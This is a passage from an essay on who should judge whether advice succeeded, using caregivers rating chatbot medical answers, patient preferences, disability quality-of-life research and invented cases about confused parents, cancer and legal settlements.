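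Before reading any answers, caregivers ranked accuracy and credibility as most important, but their later ratings were more closely tied to other qualities. A one-point rise in usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53, compared with 1.81 for accuracy. Caregivers may still care about accuracy as much as they claim. They could judge usefulness for themselves, but most answers seemed correct to them, so accuracy could have little effect on the overall rating.

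The caregivers' complaints were more informative than their scores. They wanted to know which symptoms to watch for, how long to wait and when to get help. One caregiver thought vague guidance could lead a parent to delay going to the emergency room. If an answer names the warning signs, parents are well able to watch for them, for example by checking for a rash every hour, even if they don't know whether the chatbot's diagnosis is right.

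In dementia research, professionals have usually graded the AI's answers. In *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT Responses to Dementia Caregivers' Questions*, a professional team scored ChatGPT-3.5's answers to questions from 60 Reddit posts by caregivers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, had 12 "experts", who could include family caregivers, compare ordinary ChatGPT-4o with a version the researchers had prepared for dementia care. The experts found the prepared version more relevant and easier to act on, but no more accurate. Oh, Hong and colleagues (2025), apparently describing the same panel in *Evaluating Large Language Models to Support Dementia Caregivers*, report that it had ten health professionals and only two caregivers, too few to compare the groups.

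### Whether caregivers catch more errors

None of these studies compared caregivers with other laypeople on a mix of right and wrong answers. Other laypeople often miss unsafe advice, and the reason to think caregivers would do better is that they know the patient. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends salty broth during an illness, which could harm a one-week-old baby. A parent knows the baby's age even if the chatbot wasn't told, but will catch the mistake only if they also know that newborns shouldn't have salty broth. Knowing the patient helps caregivers catch errors about the patient, such as advice that assumes he can swallow tablets, but helps much less with errors about medicine.

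Caregivers who turn to AI may also be less able than most to check its answers. Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, surveyed 1,300 American caregivers. Of the 487 who had used AI chatbots, 25 percent had used them for caregiving. This group tended to score lower on cognitive ability and internet literacy than the other chatbot users, and to feel more uncertain in their role. These differences are a reason not to assume that experience protects them, though they do not show that this group accepts more wrong answers.

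Caregivers may also be more trusting of AI than professionals are. *Self-reported understanding and attitudes of healthcare workers and caregivers toward artificial intelligence* found that caregivers at a Chinese children's hospital trusted AI's involvement in medical decisions more than health workers did, while the health workers worried more about misdiagnosis.

### A daughter asks about her father's confusion

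Suppose a man of 81 starts taking tablets for an overactive bladder on Monday. On Wednesday evening he asks where his wife is, who died six years ago. His daughter describes this to a chatbot. It replies that such tablets can cause confusion in older people, and suggests stopping them to see whether he improves over the weekend.

| The daughter can confirm | The father can report | A clinician has to judge |
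|---|---|---|
| When he took each tablet | Whether he feels dizzy or in pain | Whether the tablets, an infection or a stroke caused the confusion |
| When the confusion began, and whether it comes and goes | Whether he sees things that frighten him | Which examinations and tests he needs |
| That he also takes a sleeping pill from the chemist | Whether he took anything she doesn't know about | Whether the two drugs together are dangerous |
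| That he has a temperature | Whether he would rather keep the bladder problem than risk this again | Whether he can safely stop, and what to take instead |

The daughter can check part of the chatbot's answer by reading the leaflet in the box, which may list confusion as a side effect. That would show that the tablets can cause confusion, but not that they did in this case. The fever suggests an infection, but she hadn't thought to mention it, so the chatbot couldn't take it into account.

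The advice to wait is the dangerous part, because sudden confusion in an older person may come from an infection or a stroke and needs urgent medical attention. If she stops the tablets and her father recovers by Saturday, she will probably conclude that the chatbot was right, but waiting would have been a bad risk even if the tablets had caused the confusion.

His answers will be patchy while he is confused. She can ask him again in his clearer moments and write down his words rather than her interpretation, because "He said there were men in the garden" is more useful to a doctor than "he's paranoid".

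A clinician's opinion isn't certain either. When Krichevsky and colleagues had three raters with different levels of expertise review ChatGPT 3.5's answers about medicines, the beginner found factual errors in 46 percent of the answers, the advanced rater in 33 percent and the expert in 56 percent. But a clinician can examine the father and order a blood test, which will help more than another opinion on the chatbot's wording. The daughter may benefit most from using the chatbot to prepare for that appointment. *Is it a Reliable Guide* reports that parents already use AI in a similar way, to organise their concerns before they see a professional.

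### The caregiver's own interests

A daughter caring for her father is also affected by the treatment she is judging. If he has kept her awake for a week, a drug that makes him sleep for 14 hours will feel like an improvement, and she may sincerely report that he is "better" when he is sedated. Asking her how long he slept, what he ate and whether he held a conversation makes her relief less likely to affect the report.

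Relatives' own views can influence their decisions even when they aren't being selfish. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some surrogates don't try to. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about using an algorithm to predict what a patient would want. Five rejected the idea because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice. A doctor who asks what a patient would want may be told what the relative thinks would be good for the patient, and not notice the difference.

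Strain makes all of these tasks harder. One parent in the study by Huang and colleagues described being "overwhelmed by too much fluff" when trying to read a long answer while looking after a sick child. Someone that tired may skip the sentence about when to call an ambulance, and may also forget which night the patient's confusion began. A short written log helps with the forgetting.

The caregiver who asks a chatbot a question also rates the answer, even when someone else bears the consequences. In the survey by Monin and colleagues, 58 percent of the people who used chatbots for caregiving had looked for information and 34 percent for emotional support. A daughter who asks how to cope with her own exhaustion can judge the answer as its recipient, but if she asks about her father's tablets, the recipient is her father. If she clicks "helpful" because that reply calmed her down, the company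 learns that she felt calmer but not what happened to him.

A father may not want his daughter to ask an AI about his health at all. A useful question has to include his age, medicines and symptoms, and he may be too confused to agree to her sharing them. She can leave out his name and date of birth without making the answer worse, but leaving out a sleeping pill he takes could do so. He may also have kept things from her, such as how much he drinks, and a few minutes alone with a doctor would give him a chance to mention what he may not admit in front of her.

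### What someone at home can notice first

Despite these weaknesses, a relative may notice harm days before any professional does. The doctor who prescribed the tablets may not see the father again for three months. An emergency doctor who meets him for the first time on Thursday could mistake his confusion for long-standing dementia, unless his daughter explains that he was doing the crossword on Sunday, which no blood test can show. Similarly, the FDA accepts caregivers' counts of seizures because seizures rarely happen during appointments.

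The daughter can report the change without knowing what caused it. She doesn't need to suspect the chatbot either, as long as she mentions that the tablets were stopped on its advice. In the bromide case, the doctors didn't learn about ChatGPT until the patient had recovered enough to tell them. A relative who had seen him order the chemical might have told them about it on the first day.

Someone who sees a person every day can miss a slow decline that a visiting cousin would spot at once. Like other laypeople, a daughter caring for her father is also unlikely to notice what a chatbot left out of its advice, such as a better treatment for his bladder problem.

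## Whether the recipient or the expert decides that help succeeded

Suppose a doctor takes the confused father off his bladder tablets. Within days he knows where he is again, but he now has to leave every concert before the interval. The doctor considers the advice to stop a success. The father isn't so sure, because concerts were his main pleasure and he would have put up with a little confusion to keep them. They disagree about whether the advice helped him, even though they agree about all its effects.

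### Three questions in one verdict

People who ask whether advice helped may want to know whether it was correct, whether it served the recipient's aims, or whether the recipient understood and used it. An expert is usually the better judge of correctness, while the recipient knows best what the aims were. Neither can judge understanding alone, so someone has to ask the recipient what they plan to do and compare the answer with the advice.

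Some disputes disappear once these questions are separated. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* points out that a treatment can succeed physiologically and still leave the patient unable to do what gives their life meaning. A surgeon who says a hand operation went perfectly and a violinist who says it ended her career can both be right. In the bromide case, the man may have misapplied a correct answer, so a chemist might approve the chatbot's answer and a doctor might call the result a disaster without contradicting each other.

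Other disputes remain, because recipients can know what they wanted without knowing whether the advice achieved it. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, cite an American study of people with stable heart disease who were having a procedure on their coronary arteries. Nearly 90 percent believed that it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it wouldn't. If one of them goes ten years without a heart attack, he may wrongly credit his cardiologist's procedure, even though he is the authority on what he wanted from it.

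The father and his doctor also still disagree after answering all three questions. The advice was medically correct and he understood it, but following it meant giving up something he valued more than the doctor did. Somebody has to decide how much that loss counts when judging whether the advice helped him.

### The case for the recipient

The philosopher Nel Noddings argued in her 1984 book *Caring* that the person cared for has a part in making care succeed. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) argues that without a response from that person there is no caring relation, however hard the carer has tried. The response can be something other than gratitude, such as a patient asking a further question or carrying on with an agreed plan with more energy. Joan Tronto, another philosopher of care, also includes the receiver's response in her account.

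Noddings distinguishes the needs people express from the needs others assume they have. She describes hard-working teachers who act on assumed needs and tell their pupils, "Some day you'll thank me for this!" Such teachers may deserve moral credit, but in her view they have not established a caring relation. She had already defended this point in *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999), a reply to the philosopher Michael Slote. They clearly disagreed about whether to emphasise care as a virtue or as a relation. If care is a virtue of the carer, a doctor could care well for a patient who never felt cared for.

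This explains how correct advice can fail, but not how wrong advice could succeed because someone welcomed it. Noddings says that caring implies competence. According to *The feminist ethics of Nel Noddings*, a summary of her 1984 book, she also accepts that a carer can recognise someone's pain but mistake its cause. Her theory is about relations between people, and an LLM may have no concern for the user. But a user can still fail to take in its advice, or find that it addressed a need they didn't have.

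Informed consent gives the recipient a more practical kind of authority. A competent adult can generally refuse a treatment even if every doctor recommends it. This rule lets patients choose without implying that they will choose well, so it supports their authority to decide the aims of treatment better than their authority to judge its results. It also depends on the patient understanding the options.

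A patient's silence is poor evidence that help succeeded. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, quote a woman who learned she needed an operation while she sat in a hospital gown that wouldn't close, worried about leaving a wet patch on the chair. She heard "blah-blah-blah" and said nothing. Her consultant could easily have taken her silence for agreement.

Patients who do speak may not be believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Carel and Kidd (2014), in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare*, argue that ill people are vulnerable to this because others assume they are confused or too emotional. Carel once watched a doctor stitch a woman who had just given birth. The woman said it really hurt and asked whether he was using anaesthetic. He replied there was no need, as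 he was nearly finished.

Carel and Kidd also describe doctors who believe patients too readily, such as when people with Munchausen syndrome feign or cause their own symptoms. They want doctors to treat patients as authorities "at least in certain respects". Kidd and Carel accept that many patients understand some aspects of their treatment less well than their doctors do. They object that doctors ask patients for facts, such as where it hurts, but don't let them help decide what matters.

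Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, doubt that the stitching scene shows an injustice. If the doctor had one stitch left, an anaesthetic would have meant at least two more jabs, which also hurt. He may have taken the patient's complaint seriously but failed to explain his decision. Nobody reports having asked the patient or the doctor. Nielsen and colleagues found no study that measured how common such injustice is in health care, and no criterion for deciding a case when the patient and an observer disagree.

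Separating the questions resolves part of this case. The woman knew how much the stitching hurt, and the doctor knew how many stitches were left and what an injection would involve. But only she could say whether she would rather have had the injection, and he didn't ask. So she could have a fair complaint even if he made the right medical decision and had no prejudice against her.

### How outsiders judge life with a disability

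The best evidence for trusting recipients' judgment is about their own quality of life. In a 2021 survey of 714 American physicians, 82.4 percent said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. But disabled people generally report a quality of life equal to other people's or only slightly lower, according to *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*.

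In a starker comparison, *Surrogate Wars* reports that only 18 percent of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 percent of patients with such an injury said they were. These figures are second-hand and leave out anyone who had died or couldn't answer. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites a less positive result from interviews with 153 disabled people, in which 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

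*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that the main explanation can't be that disabled people use the scale differently, for example by comparing themselves with others of their age. Healthy people who imagine a disability think mostly about what would change, and they underestimate how well people adapt.

These mistakes could affect who gets treatment. In an experiment with physicians and medical students in Israel, *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* found that more than 60 percent gave hypothetical patients with paralysed legs lower priority for a ventilator than similar patients without a disability. Those who thought disabled people had a lower quality of life were more likely to do this, but the experiment can't show that this belief was the cause.

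### The case for the expert

Recipients can't object to an error they don't know about. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* describes Linda, a healthy 58-year-old who has breast surgery because the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. A pathologist examines the tissue and finds no cancer. Without that examination, Linda would probably have been grateful to the surgeon for the rest of her life, believing the operation had saved her.

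Gratitude may not be sincere. According to the summary of Noddings's book, someone who senses that a carer isn't genuine may act as if they feel cared for, in effect looking after the carer. For example, a patient may smile and nod for the sake of a tired doctor.

Experts can also question the recipient's aims. People sometimes lower their wishes to fit their circumstances, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. Suppose a woman has lived with broken heating for six winters and says she only wants her landlord to leave her alone. A chatbot helps her write a polite letter, and he leaves her alone. She got what she asked for, but a housing lawyer would say the landlord owed her repairs that she had stopped requesting. Telling her about her rights might not be enough, because she may know them and have given up on them.

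This argument is risky because an expert could use it to dismiss anyone who is content with a life the expert wouldn't want. The physicians in the survey might say that disabled people have merely adapted, but adapting can also mean learning what a life is like by living it, which the physicians haven't done.

*A Matter of Taste?* offers another interpretation, based on people with the paralysing disease ALS who use feeding tubes. It argues that people asked about their quality of life report the good things they still experience, rather than weighing the good against the bad. If so, their answers are honest but don't show that their lives couldn't be better, since someone who enjoys her life with a feeding tube may still need a better wheelchair.

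A practical test is to offer the person the better option. If the landlord offers to repair the heating tomorrow and the woman accepts gladly, she wanted it all along. If she understands the offer and still says no, perhaps because she dreads having workmen in the flat, the lawyer has much less reason to call her preference adaptive. The test doesn't work for options that nobody can offer, such as undoing a spinal injury. In those cases, the person's own account deserves more weight than what an outsider imagines.

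### Misreading a preference as a diagnostic error

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' preferences matter*, give both sides a part in the verdict. Many medical decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning that there is more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the patient values. The right treatment then depends on two diagnoses:

T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)

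T is the treatment, D<sub>M</sub> is the medical diagnosis, and D<sub>P</sub> is the preference diagnosis, the doctor's inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. A doctor who gets the preference wrong has made a diagnostic error, just like one who mistakes a cyst for a tumour.

Their example is Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. Her surgeon recommends a mastectomy, and the operation succeeds. Then she talks to a friend of the same age who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer caused trouble. Susan realises she would have done the same. Linda's hospital started an investigation, but nobody investigates Susan's case, because on paper nothing went wrong.

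Mulley and colleagues cite research suggesting that such errors are common. Doctors believed that keeping their breast was the top priority for 71 percent of breast cancer patients, but it was for only 7 percent. Doctors also believed that living as long as possible was the top priority for 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy, when the true figure was 59 percent. These gaps don't show how often patients got the wrong treatment, because a doctor who is wrong about patients in general could still ask her own patients what they want.

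Trials of better information come closer. In a British trial of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding, 48 percent had surgery after ordinary care, compared with 38 percent after a decision aid (material that explains the options) and an interview about their preferences. If the information was balanced, at least one in ten women given ordinary care had an operation she would have turned down with more help. Two of the summary's three authors disclose ties to organisations that produce decision aids, which is a reason to look at the trials themselves.

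*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* says that doctors should begin a preference diagnosis with what similar patients have wanted, using data from people who are actually ill, instead of asking what they would do themselves or tell their mother. They should then explain the options and watch how the patient reacts. If a well-informed patient's choice fits her stated priorities, the doctor has nothing left to infer. If it doesn't, the doctor should say so and encourage her to think again.

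An LLM could do some of this, and has more time for it than most doctors. But it would need to ask what the user cares about before recommending anything, and it can't see the user's face.

### Three cases

The three positions give different verdicts on the same invented cases.

| Case | Recipient decides | Expert decides | Informed preference decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is grateful for false reassurance | Success | Failure | Failure |
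| A singer declines the surgery most likely to save her life | Success | Failure | Success, if she understood the odds |
| A client gives up money for an apology | Success | Failure | Success, if she knew what she was giving up |

In the first case, a woman asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast, which is cancer. The chatbot tells her it is a harmless cyst, and she sleeps properly for the first time in a week. Her relief clearly doesn't mean that the chatbot helped her. People who think the recipient decides whether help succeeded can reply that she wanted to *be* safe, not just to feel safe, so the advice failed by her own standard. This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it must accept that somebody else may know better than she does whether she got what she wanted.

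The expert gets that case right and has more trouble with the singer. Suppose surgery for throat cancer gives her a 70 percent chance of being alive in five years but takes her voice, while radiotherapy gives her a 60 percent chance and spares it. If surviving with her voice is worth 1 to her and surviving without it is worth v, radiotherapy serves her better when

0.60 × 1 > 0.70 × v, or v < 0.86

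An expert who looks only at survival will call radiotherapy a mistake, however much the singer values keeping their voice. A good doctor would count the voice too, but has to ask the singer how much it matters because a scan can't show that. The doctor is then no longer the only one deciding whether the treatment succeeded.

Suppose she says that v is 0.95 and still chooses radiotherapy. The doctor should point out that her choice doesn't fit her answer. She may have misunderstood the odds, or she may have put a number on something she had never thought of in numbers. If she understands the odds and still chooses radiotherapy, her choice is probably better evidence of what she values than the number she gave.

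The third case concerns a woman whose mother died after hospital staff ignored her calls for help. The hospital offers £15,000 and admits nothing. Her lawyer advises her to accept because a court is unlikely to award more. She turns it down and uses a chatbot to write a complaint, which gets her a letter of apology. A lawyer who measures success by money will say she lost £15,000. Noddings would call the money an assumed need and the apology an expressed need. Noddings rewrites the golden rule so that we treat others as they would want, not as we would want in their place.

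Some clients who don't care about money at first do care a few months later, when the funeral bill is due. That is a reason for the lawyer to warn her, but not to overrule her. Only she can say whether the letter is the apology she wanted. If it regrets "any distress caused", she may feel worse, even if the lawyer thinks no one could have got better wording.

Letting her decide is less convincing if she is delighted with her letter because the chatbot never mentioned that she could have taken the money and still made the complaint. She turned down the money because she thought taking it meant giving up the apology, and she never rejected having both. Her refusal therefore doesn't show that she lost nothing she wanted, as her defenders may claim.

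Asking what each person would choose if fully informed works fairly well in all three cases, but Mulley and colleagues admit that hardly any patient is ever fully informed. The verdict therefore usually rests on what an expert thinks the patient would say, and a confident lawyer could likewise insist that the client would "really" want the money. Requiring experts to check their guess with the person and accept a well-informed answer is meant to guard against this, but they cannot check if she has died or can no longer communicate.

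The other weakness of asking what someone would choose if he knew everything is that some people don't want the information. Suppose a man of 90 asks a chatbot about his cough and says he would rather not hear about anything serious. The question ignores the choice he has already made. An adviser could ask how much he wants to know before naming any illness. But if the cough might be treatable pneumonia, he could die if the chatbot keeps quiet, so it should at least tell him to see a doctor that day. Respecting his wish is easier when the illness has no treatment, but the chatbot can't tell whether that is so from a description of a cough.

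### When the recipient learns of the error later

Suppose the woman with the lump finds out eight months later that it is cancer. She is now furious with the chatbot she once thanked. The advice hasn't changed, and it did help her sleep at the time. But her new opinion is better evidence of how good the advice was, because she knows more.

Later opinions can mislead too, because a bad result can make good advice look bad. Suppose a chatbot had instead told 100 women that a lump like theirs was probably harmless but that a doctor should examine it within two weeks. If three of them turn out to have cancer, those three may feel that "harmless" misled them, although the advice was correct and would have got them to a doctor in time. A fair judge would assess the advice by what the chatbot knew, and what it should have asked, when it answered.

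Susan's regret is different because no bad result caused it. She learned about an option, which is a good reason to revise her opinion of the advice. But her friend was also alive and well when they talked. If the friend had died of the cancer that spring, Susan might have felt lucky to have had the surgery, yet her surgeon would have been just as wrong not to find out what she wanted. The best evidence of her preference would have been what she told her surgeon before either woman knew how things would turn out.

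Recipients can also come to accept a harm. A person paralysed as a result of bad advice may truthfully say five years later that life is good. The research on disability gives us reason to believe them, but not to excuse the adviser. Otherwise, people would be less accountable for causing an injury when the injured person coped well with it.

Mulley and colleagues want the health service to measure how often doctors misread patients' preferences, and they suggest in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* that doctors should ideally learn of such mistakes quickly. An AI company could similarly ask users again after some months and let them change their rating, since otherwise its records will still list the woman with the lump as a satisfied user.
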